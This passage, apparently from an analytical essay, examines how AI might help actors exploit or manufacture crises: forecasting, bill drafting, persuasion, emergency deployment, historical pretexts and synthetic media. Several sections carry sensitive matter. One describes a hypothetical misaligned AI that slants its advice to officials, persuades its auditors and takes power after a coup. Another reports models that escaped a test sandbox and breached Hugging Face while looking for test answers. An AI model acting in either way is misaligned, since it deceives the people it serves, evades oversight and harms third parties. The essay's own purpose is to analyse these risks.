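Its complaint about copying is harder to dismiss. When the institute gave GPT-4.5, an older model, the market prices for events, its forecasts matched those prices almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, later compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they had seen. By 11 August, 442 entrants had done worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it, and the superforecasters had not beaten it either.

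An AI whose forecasts only match public market prices gives its owner no private knowledge. Some traders seem to have beaten the market with AI. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. But with so many traders, a few would do extremely well by luck, so we can't tell from one result how much skill was involved.

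#### Conflict and financial crises

ForecastBench takes some questions from ACLED, a database of political violence, and others from economic and financial statistics. The July results do not give separate scores for these subjects. The questions come from templates applied to regular data series, so they mostly test how well a system predicts the normal movement of a series rather than a crisis, which is a break in that movement.

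Good Judgment describes a more relevant test, in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did as well as the market, partly because it relied on trackers of market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent. The market was in the low nineties, and the AI dropped below 90 before moving back up. The Federal Reserve cut rates, but one meeting is weak evidence that the superforecasters have better judgement.

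Good Judgment also points to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Market prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The company argues that an AI tied to market prices would have made the same mistake as the markets. This is plausible, but the comparison did not include an AI.

### Knowing the date and being ready

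Suppose a banking panic has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any given month. A forecaster who says "2 per cent" every month will be accurate over the long run but will never tell anyone when to prepare. A much better forecaster might notice warning signs and raise the estimate to 10 per cent. Nine out of ten of those warnings would still be followed by a month without a panic.

Skilled forecasters can give somewhat earlier warning. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. But these forecasters answered questions that somebody had already thought to ask, and few people would have asked in the summer of 2001 about an attack with hijacked airliners.

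An actor can prepare to use a crisis window without knowing when it will open. The Treasury wrote its "Break the Glass" plan in April 2008 without knowing when banks would fail, or whether they would. Suppose an actor prepares plans for 20 possible crises, each with a 3 per cent chance of happening in a given year. If the crises are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 46 per cent within a year (1 − 0.97²⁰) and about 84 per cent within three years. The actor will therefore probably get to use one of its plans within three years, even though it can't predict which.

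The main obstacle to preparing this way has been the amount of work involved, and AI reduces it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking the forecasting company FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes, and within five it gave a 7 per cent chance and explained its reasons. Telling the Future estimates that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. An office that once had the staff to study three possible crises could now study dozens.

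Companies already sell something like this. Mantic, a British forecasting firm, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in the company's sector and has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Its systems can also write their own questions about the future, which helps clients who don't know what to ask.

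A plan for a crisis that hasn't happened depends on conditional forecasts, such as what Congress would accept if several banks failed. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary questions about whether an event will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that experts still thought AI was worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

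A large collection of plans could also fail as Britain's influenza bill did, because the plans were written for a different crisis from the one that came. AI might catch some of these mistakes by testing each plan against many variations of the crisis, but the actor would still need to recognise in the first days which variation had arrived.

### Drafting and lobbying

AI can write a law that a legislature will pass. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously approved a short ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. The following month Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had proposed it, revealed that ChatGPT had written the text. He had not told his colleagues or changed a word of it.

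Governments have since made larger plans. The United Arab Emirates announced an office for AI-assisted lawmaking in April 2025 and expected it to make the process 70 per cent faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the American transport department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini.

The Porto Alegre ordinance was simple and uncontroversial, whereas a crisis law changes many older laws at once, and mistakes in it can have large consequences. But that complexity also makes AI useful to people who did not write the bill. With a capable AI, an ordinary member's office could have seen within minutes how the PATRIOT Act's insertions and deletions changed older statutes. That would have reduced the advantage of the lawyers behind the earlier proposals.

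A lobbyist or an official also needs to know who will support or oppose a measure. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can work this out from public records. It uses 1,233 laws, rules and other policy documents, mainly about AI. Using only information from before each decision, the system predicts whether the measure will pass, which of 34 types of organisation it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them.

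The running example is the American chip export controls of October 2022. Those rules affected foreign factories and toolmakers that the text never named, and each responded differently. The best predictions of who gains and who loses came from a model with extra training on the records. Splitting the work among several AI agents, each playing one organisation, did not improve on it. The test covers effects visible in public records, but the crucial facts in a crisis negotiation are often private, such as what a hesitant senator would accept in return for a vote.

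AI can also make it easier to contact legislators. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the AI's emails almost as often as the human ones, with response rates less than two percentage points apart. A reply shows that an office took the message for genuine, but not whether the message changed a vote.

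### Can AI out-persuade experts?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom had several conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

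The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, since the most successful in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, chose the proposals themselves, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. After losing to the AI, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

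| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement caused by the humans (points) | How much further the AI shifted it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best online workers from a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

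In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

#### Why the AI won

The AI replied almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI normally made about 37 factual claims in a conversation, but only about 12 under these limits. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasive success very closely.

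False claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the claims were false. This is worrying because legislators who have a day to read a bill also have little time to check what people tell them about it.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A campaign to change public opinion permanently would need to repeat its message, but in a crisis policy window a persuader may only need someone to stay convinced until the vote.

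#### Would it work on legislators?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested paid volunteers on an online platform, who had little to lose by changing their minds. Legislators risk more, because they answer to a party and voters and have a record of past positions, and their advisers can tell them when an argument is wrong. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so expertise offers limited protection. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few strangers could get that much of a senator's time during a crisis, even with AI's help.

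Neither this research nor the email experiment tested legislators who had to vote within days. Time pressure could make persuasion easier, because members cannot check claims, or harder, because they stop listening to anyone except party leaders. In the second case, an AI would help most by briefing a leader whom members already trust.

### A time budget for the 2008 rescue

The 2008 bank rescue took 13 days from the Treasury's request to the president's signature. The figures below divide those days among the main kinds of work to show where AI might have saved time. They are illustrative guesses, since the work overlapped and nobody recorded it this way.

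| Step | Estimated days in 2008 | Estimated days with capable AI | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 2 | 0.5 | Lawyers checking the text |
| Briefing members | 2.5 | 1.5 | Members questioning officials and deciding whether to believe them |
| Bargaining | 4.5 | 4 | Leaders making promises and getting members to accept them |
| Counting votes | 2 | 1.5 | Members making up their minds and saying so honestly |
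| Formal procedure | 2 | 2 | Committee reports, debates, votes and days when a chamber doesn't meet |
| Total | 13 | 9.5 | |

Drafting is the easiest step to shorten. AI could have written most of the 2008 bailout bill in hours once negotiators agreed on what it should do. It could also have answered questions from members of Congress about how asset purchases work. But at the hearings members also asked whether to trust Henry Paulson with $700 billion, and a better explanation of the purchases would not have settled that.

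Bargaining depends on trust and votes. A leader who offers a tax break must be able to deliver it, and the member who accepts must explain the decision to constituents. AI could suggest a trade nobody had thought of, but people would still have to agree to it. Procedure is also slow for reasons unrelated to how fast people think. For example, after rejecting the first bill on Monday 29 September, the House did not sit on Tuesday or Wednesday because of the Jewish New Year.

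On these guesses, AI saves three and a half days, or 27 per cent. Even if drafting and briefing took no time and nothing else changed, the process would still take eight and a half days. Speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

Better vote counting might have mattered more than the table suggests. House leaders held the first vote without enough support. An AI that studied members' past votes, election prospects and public statements might have warned that the bill would fail. But avoiding the defeat might not have made the law pass sooner, because leaders might have needed longer to win over opponents without the market fall that followed the defeat.

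These estimates assume that everyone has the same tools. If only one side has them, it gains more from its head start than from a shorter process. Suppose negotiators exchange three long drafts, and one side needs eight hours to study each draft while the other needs ten minutes. The faster side gains almost a day in total to find weak points and prepare its next offers. It could also notice a broad phrase that its opponents had missed, such as the one that later let the Treasury rescue carmakers.

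### Deploying AI under emergency powers

A government could also use a crisis to introduce AI itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could take control of a state with AI that outperforms the best human experts. Its argument about crises starts from leaders' dependence on other people. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and civil servants can delay it, resign or tell the press. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only him would remove that constraint.

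Forethought expects that in normal times, government AI systems would face close scrutiny, with pressure to make them follow the law and not just the leader's instructions. A war, pandemic, natural disaster or political unrest could weaken that scrutiny. A head of state might then use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly, leaving other branches of government and the public little chance to examine it. Officials in a hurry might never properly settle the key question of how the system should act when the leader's orders conflict with the law.

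AI could also expand a government's power without any new law. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal authority. Cheap AI labour could let officials enforce rules against far more people or target opponents. Forethought adds that AI could search for gaps in the law that help a leader gather power. Emergency laws often contain broad powers that nobody expects ministers to use in full, so this risk would be greater after powers are delegated in a rush.

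Governments have deployed other technology in this way. In March 2020 Israel's cabinet used emergency regulations to let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, track the phones of people who might have been exposed to COVID-19. The cabinet acted overnight, while a parliamentary committee was still considering the plan. This supports Forethought's claim that emergencies can reduce scrutiny before deployment. But in April the Supreme Court ruled that the tracking could not continue without legislation.

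Forethought's wider argument, published in April 2025, depends on AI far more capable than what existed then. Since then, Hackenburg and colleagues have found that AI can outperform experts at persuasion, one of the abilities on Forethought's list, though only in text conversations. AI that could replace most of a civil service or an army would be a much larger step. An emergency would also make it harder to install complicated new systems, because the staff needed to connect and test them would be busy with the crisis.

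### Who would have the advantage?

How much AI would help an actor depends largely on whether others have similar AI. The leading forecasting systems perform at similar levels. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind all reached the superforecasters' level on ForecastBench, and Astral Codex Ten puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised ones. Some of the best forecasts are also free. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes predictions from three AI companies beside those of human experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

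Each of the six crisis laws passed in less than six months, so even an opponent only six months behind in AI would not have an equally good model until after the vote. Forethought also points out that companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the most dangerous abilities. It expects the gap to widen if AI begins to speed up its own development. A founder of the forecasting firm Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems.

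Forethought agrees that wide access to AI would be protective, because if everyone had the same abilities, different groups could keep each other in check and a small group would struggle to take over. Hackenburg and colleagues note, however, that even when both sides in a debate use the best AI, the companies that build it can decide which positions it will argue for.

The other main limit is access, since even an excellent analysis from outside has to reach one of the few leaders who control the wording of the decision. People already in office therefore have the most to gain from AI in a short window. They have the formal powers, the confidential information and the attention of other decision-makers, and AI would add speed.

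#### A company

An AI company might have the most capable system in the country before anyone else knew how good it was. The company could prepare for many crises, produce a bill on the first day of one and offer its own product as part of the response. It would still need allies in government, because it could not declare an emergency, call a vote or compel anyone to adopt its text.

An AI company's reputation would depend on the crisis. Legislators distrust banks after a financial crash, and they would probably distrust AI companies after a serious AI accident. But in a pandemic or a cyberattack, officials might see the same company as one of the few able to help. A government that came to depend on the company's systems during the emergency could find it hard to regulate or replace the company later, even if the company had deceived no one.

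#### A head of state

A national leader can use standing emergency powers, so needs AI less than a company does. Better drafting or persuasion would add little for a leader with a secure majority, such as Viktor Orbán in 2020.

AI would help such a leader more afterwards. Someone with broad powers still needs people to write decrees, monitor compliance and answer legal challenges, and AI could do much of that work. During the negotiations, AI could also help a president without a secure majority identify which legislators to approach and what to offer them. Opponents with good AI could examine each decree as fast as the government issued it, if the government published the decree and the data behind it. A head of state can often prevent that by keeping information secret.

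#### A misaligned AI

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might not need to predict or open a crisis window if officials were already asking it for advice. It could influence a decision by leaving an option out of a summary or exaggerating a risk. Officials with the least time to check its advice would be the most exposed. If the president's staff and congressional staff relied on the same model, the same distortion could reach both, and each might take the other's agreement as confirmation.

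Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could use persuasion on the people meant to audit them. Forethought considers a scenario in which someone attempts a coup with an AI that seems loyal but is misaligned, and succeeds until the AI takes power for itself. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and neither work reports an actual case.

It is uncertain whether such a system could keep its aims hidden through a crisis. The system would have to give slanted advice that still looked sensible to experts and to any other AI that checked it. Fewer reviewers would check the advice during the crisis, but journalists, courts and political opponents would study the same decisions later, with much more time.

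## Could a crisis be manufactured, and would AI make that easier?

An actor that has prepared for a crisis still has to wait for one, unless it can cause one or convince people that one has begun. Critics of emergency laws often accuse governments of inventing the emergency. The accusation can mean four different things:

- A leader exploits a real crisis. The leader did not cause the event, but uses it to gain powers that it does not call for.
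- A leader exaggerates a threat. Some danger exists, or might exist, and officials present it as larger or more certain than their evidence shows.
- Officials misreport an event. They announce an attack or accident that did not happen, perhaps because they believe at first that it did.
- Someone stages an event. They carry out or fake an attack and arrange for somebody else to get the blame.

All four can lead to the same vote in a legislature, but they are discovered in different ways. Intelligence files can reveal an exaggeration, and raw radar or radio records can reveal a misreported attack. A staged event is usually discovered when a participant talks or investigators seize documents, so it can stay hidden for as long as the people behind it hold power.

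### Historical pretexts

#### The Reichstag fire

On the night of 27 February 1933, fire destroyed the main chamber of the Reichstag, the German parliament. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch communist, inside the building. Adolf Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks and faced an election in six days. His government said the fire was the signal for a communist uprising. The next day President Paul von Hindenburg used an emergency power in the constitution to issue a decree that suspended freedom of speech and assembly and let police hold people without charge.

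No uprising had begun. In December 1933 Germany's highest court convicted van der Lubbe but acquitted the four other communists on trial, although it blamed communists in general for the fire. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

Historians still dispute who set the fire. Fritz Tobias argued in a series of magazine articles from 1959 that van der Lubbe had acted alone, and many historians came to agree. Benjamin Hett replied in *Burning the Reichstag* (2014) that one man could not have started such a large fire so quickly, and that Nazi stormtroopers were probably involved. In 2019 German newspapers published a sworn statement from 1955 in which a former stormtrooper said he had driven van der Lubbe to the Reichstag and had smelled burning when they arrived, though this was one man's memory of a night 22 years earlier. Hitler exploited the fire and exaggerated the threat behind it in either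 case, but if Hett is right, the Nazis also staged it.

#### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 Congress authorised the use of force against Iraq, after the Bush administration told it that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In July 2004, 21 months later, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that most of the main judgements in the key intelligence assessment were overstated or went beyond the evidence. That autumn, American inspectors in Iraq reported finding no stockpiles.

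In 2004, the committee mostly blamed the intelligence agencies. A later committee report, which most Republican members rejected, found that Bush and his officials had also stated some claims more firmly than the intelligence supported. Officials can therefore exaggerate a threat they sincerely believe in.

#### The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, in bad weather, the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. Within hours the commander at the scene, Captain John Herrick, cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful and suggested a full review before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson announced air strikes that same night.

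Congress did not know about Herrick's doubts. On 7 August, three days after the reported attack, it voted 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate to authorise Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia. Senators questioned the second attack in hearings in 1968. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that it had never happened and that agency staff had selected and altered intercepted messages in a way that supported the original mistake. The agency released his study in 2005, 41 years after the vote.

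#### The Gleiwitz incident

On the evening of 31 August 1939, a small group of SS men seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with Polish sympathies whom police had arrested the day before. German radio blamed Polish insurgents, and Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, described it more than six years later, in a sworn statement for the Nuremberg trials in November 1945.

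The deception achieved little. Hitler had already ordered the invasion and did not need a legislature's consent. Britain and France, the governments he had most reason to mislead, declared war on Germany two days after the invasion began.

| Case | What was false | Main decision | When the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstag fire, 1933 | The communist uprising, and possibly who set the fire | Emergency decree the next day | Historians still dispute who set the fire |
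| Iraq's weapons, 2002 | How certain and how advanced the weapons programmes were | Authorisation of force in October 2002 | After 21 months |
| Second Tonkin attack, 1964 | The attack itself | Authorisation of force after three days | Public doubts after about three and a half years, official study after 41 years |
| Gleiwitz, 1939 | Who the attackers were | Invasion the next morning | After six years |

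Exposure came long after the decision in every case, but the list is biased. Fakes that reporters quickly expose rarely get into history books, and nobody can list the ones that remain secret. The Tonkin case is the most worrying for a legislature because the doubts existed before the vote but did not reach the people voting.

### South Korea, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He called the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, "anti-state" forces who sympathised with North Korea, and complained that they had impeached senior officials and cut his budget. He did not cite any new attack.

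South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly building, but lawmakers broke through the blockade (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). By about 1 a.m. 190 of the 300 members were inside, and all 190 voted to end martial law, including 18 from President Yoon's party. His cabinet lifted martial law about six hours after it began. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

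#### The drones over Pyongyang

Two months before martial law, North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop propaganda leaflets. Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun vaguely denied it, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the flights. Tensions rose sharply but no fighting followed, according to KIOS's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026).

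Investigators came to believe that Yoon had sent the drones so that North Korea would retaliate and give him a reason to declare martial law. They charged him, Kim and Yeo In-hyung, the former head of military counterintelligence, in November 2025, about 13 months after the flights (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)).

The Seoul Central District Court convicted all three on 12 June 2026. Yoon and Kim received 30 years each, and Yeo received 15. The presiding judge, Lee Jeong-yeop, said they had "used the guise of a military operation" to provoke the North and create an emergency, i24NEWS's *South Korea sentences ex-President Yoon to 30-year jail sentence* reported. The court found that Yeo had discussed the timing of martial law with Kim and taken steps to keep the operation secret, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Yoon convicted in North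 Korea drone case* (2026).

Yoon denies any link between the drones and martial law. His lawyers said that the flights were a legitimate response to thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons the North had sent over the border, and that nobody had briefed him on the mission. The court answered that the operation could not have gone ahead without his approval.

On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court also found that Yoon had intended to create the conditions for martial law. But it reduced his sentence to 23 years because it treated abuse of power and aiding the enemy as one offence instead of two, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* (2026). Kim's sentence fell to 23 years and Yeo's to ten.

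Yoon could still appeal the finding to the Supreme Court, which has been strict about proof of intent in a related case. In November it voted nine to three to overturn former Prime Minister Han Duck-soo's conviction for helping to impose martial law, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help (WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*). Intent is also the hardest part of the drone case, because nobody disputes that the North sent the balloons. A ruling on Yoon's separate appeal against a life sentence for insurrection is due on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

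#### What stopped it

If the courts are right, Yoon tried to manufacture a crisis by provoking North Korea into a real attack whose cause would be hidden. North Korea did not attack, and he declared martial law without the emergency he had wanted. The Assembly rejected it two and a half hours later, long before anyone had proved anything about the drones.

Legislators did not have to expose the plot, because they could see that the country was not at war. If North Korean shells had been landing in the South that night, some legislators might have hesitated, and more soldiers might have obeyed orders to clear the Assembly building. Better AI would not obviously have helped Yoon. He had neither retaliation from Pyongyang nor the Assembly's consent, and he could not have produced either with more convincing text or video.

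### Synthetic media and false alarms

#### From the Pentagon to a railway bridge

On the morning of 22 May 2023, an image of black smoke beside a building supposedly at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. One account that shared it had a paid "verified" badge and a name that suggested a link to the news company Bloomberg. The S&P 500 share index fell by about 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes. The fire department in Arlington, where the Pentagon stands, said there had been no explosion. Researchers noticed that a fence in the picture merged into the building, and that nobody else had posted a photograph from one of the busiest office areas in the country.

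AI images have become much harder to recognise since then, but a false alarm doesn't need a good image. On 7 April 2025, as share prices fell over new American tariffs, social media accounts and then the broadcaster CNBC reported that Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause. The report came from a garbled account of an interview with one of his advisers. American shares gained more than $2 trillion in value within minutes, then lost most of it when the White House denied the story. A single sentence with no image had moved prices far more than the Pentagon picture did. Investors badly wanted news about tariffs, and the report was plausible. Trump did announce a 90-day pause two days later.

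A fake can also force officials to act before they know whether to believe it. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northern England, someone posted a picture, apparently made with AI, of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while engineers inspected the bridge and confirmed that the picture was fake, and 32 services ran late. Stopping the trains was the right decision given what Network Rail knew, so a hoaxer could have the same effect again.

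After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard found seven fabricated or misleading images and videos of the operation. Together they drew more than 14 million views on X in under two days. Journalists identified one widely shared picture as AI-generated from a hidden watermark that Google adds to images from its AI tools. The capture was real, and the fakes mostly added detail to a story that people already believed. View counts do not measure how many people were deceived, or whether any of them acted on it.

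#### Voices on the telephone

Someone who wanted to influence a crisis decision might do better to deceive a few officials than the public. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) found that people judged a cloned voice and the real one to belong to the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time.

In June 2025 an unknown person used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The State Department warned its embassies in early July. Officials described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. The targets had other ways to reach Rubio's office and time to use them. A minister who had an hour to respond to a reported attack would have less time to call back, although governments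 keep secure lines for such moments.

#### Coordinated false accounts

In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to revolt. On 23 June 2025, while Israel was bombing Evin prison in Tehran, the network posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison gate. Several international news outlets used the video before anyone established that it was fake. The researchers found the network partly by comparing the times of its posts with the times of the strikes. They thought an Israeli agency or contractor most likely ran the network but could not prove it.

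Most of the network's posts attracted little attention from real users, and no revolt followed. The case still comes close to an attempt to manufacture a crisis, because the accounts combined a real attack with false pictures and a call to rise up.

AI makes such work easier. *Generative propaganda* (Morgan Wack and colleagues, 2025) examines a Russian-linked website that began rewriting news articles with an OpenAI model in 2023. The site more than doubled its daily output, and readers in an experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The operators gave themselves away by leaving some of their instructions to the AI in the published text. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* that AI could soon run thousands of accounts that adapt to each other and to their audience. This is a forecast, and nobody has measured such a network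 changing a government's decision.

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows that an allegation about fake accounts can itself lead to an extraordinary decision. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, including about 25,000 accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, although nobody had established how many votes the accounts had changed. The court relied on intelligence that the public could hardly check, though the evidence of coordination may have been sound.

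#### Bank runs

A false belief can cause a real banking crisis, because even a healthy bank may fail if enough customers think it is about to and withdraw their money. Bulgaria came close to this in June 2014, without AI. A week after one Bulgarian bank had collapsed, anonymous messages warned that another, First Investment Bank, was in trouble. Customers withdrew about 800 million leva, or €400 million, in one day. Within three days the European Commission had approved a state credit line of 3.3 billion leva for the banks. Police traced the messages and arrested several people.

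Bank customers can now move money faster. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day. Two days later, American officials used an existing emergency exception to guarantee all its deposits, including those above the normal limit. J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues found in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* that banks that were discussed more on Twitter beforehand lost more of their market value in the panic, even after allowing for their financial weaknesses. But the fear that spread through these posts was justified in Silicon Valley Bank's case, because it had large real losses on its bonds.

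In February 2025 the research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper estimated how AI-generated rumours might affect bank deposits. They showed fake material to British bank customers, about a third of whom said they were "extremely likely" to move their money. Another 27 per cent said "somewhat likely". The researchers calculated that £10 of social media advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits.

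That figure depends on people doing what they told a survey they would do, and most people never act on such intentions. Real customers would also hear from their bank, the regulator and the press, and most know that the state insures their deposits up to a limit. Still, a bank run is probably the easiest kind of crisis to start with false information, because the harm begins as soon as enough people believe the rumour, and a bank that has lost its deposits may not recover when the truth comes out.

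### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI systems caused a real security incident that nobody is known to have staged for political ends. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that it had stopped an intrusion into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system drove the attack "end to end", and the company used its own AI to detect and analyse it.

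The agents had broken in on 11 July, and Hugging Face had cut off their access two days later. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset, used flaws in the software that processed it to get further into the company's systems, and carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was behind them. The company reported the intrusion to the police as the work of an unknown attacker.

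On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The models had escaped from a test environment where the company was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. Fortune (2026) reported that they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Neither account includes a political aim, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

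#### Ten days against three

The public learned who was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, when OpenAI explained it. That was ten days after the break-in began and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. In 2001, both chambers of Congress authorised military force three days after the September 11 attacks. At that speed, Congress would have voted on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face's disclosure. If the three days were counted from the disclosure instead, the vote would have come on 19 July, two days before the public knew who was responsible.

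Congress did nothing like this in July, and the breach was far too small to justify it. But an AI-driven attack on a power grid or a payment system might lead to demands for a response within the same three days. Investigators could know exactly what the attackers had done but not who had sent them, and a government could then blame whichever rival suited it.

The comparison is weak because officials in 2001 suspected al-Qaeda almost at once, and Secretary of State Colin Powell named Osama bin Laden as a suspect on 13 September. The authorisation also let the president decide who was responsible, so Congress could vote before the evidence was complete. Giving a president similar power after a cyberattack would be riskier, because outsiders would have far less evidence for checking the president's choice.

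Ten days may also be a short time to trace an AI-driven attack. OpenAI could compare Hugging Face's account with its own test records, and it chose to come forward, whereas someone who had staged the attack would have kept quiet. But OpenAI could have found the source sooner. Its technical report acknowledged that it had missed several signs in the preceding weeks that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Had it noticed them in time, it might have identified the source before the public heard of the attack.

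An incident like this could also give an excuse to a company or intelligence service that deliberately used AI agents to cause a crisis. If caught, it could call the crisis a test that had gone wrong. To check that claim, investigators would need the instructions people had given the agents, which would be in the suspect's own files. OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to confirm its understanding of what had happened, but it did so voluntarily.

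### What limits fabrication?

#### Independent evidence

A fake of a public event has to match the other evidence people can see. A real explosion at the Pentagon would have produced hundreds of phone videos, emergency calls and hospital patients within minutes. An AI could generate many false videos, but it could not produce casualties in a hospital or rubble for a television crew to film. Satellites, ships' tracking signals and earthquake sensors add records that no single government controls.

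This protection is weak when there are few independent witnesses. Nobody outside the navy and the intelligence agencies could check what happened to the *Maddox* at night in 1964. Much of a cyberattack is also invisible to outsiders, as is secret intelligence about an enemy's plans. An actor with an AI advantage would therefore have more to gain from faking computer records or intercepted messages than from faking a bombed building.

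#### Rival intelligence services

Foreign governments have their own sources and often a reason to expose a lie. On 3 February 2022, the United States said that Russia was planning a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors, as a pretext for invasion. On 18 February, the Russian-backed leaders in eastern Ukraine published videos announcing an urgent evacuation. Journalists and open-source researchers found from the files' metadata that the leaders had recorded them two days earlier.

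The researchers took hours to make the kind of discovery that had taken six years after Gleiwitz. Russia still invaded on 24 February, because President Vladimir Putin did not need to convince a sceptical parliament. The exposure probably helped Ukraine's allies agree on a response quickly. Early exposure can deny a leader the support of people who still have a choice, but it cannot stop a leader who already has the power to act without them.

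#### Fear of exposure

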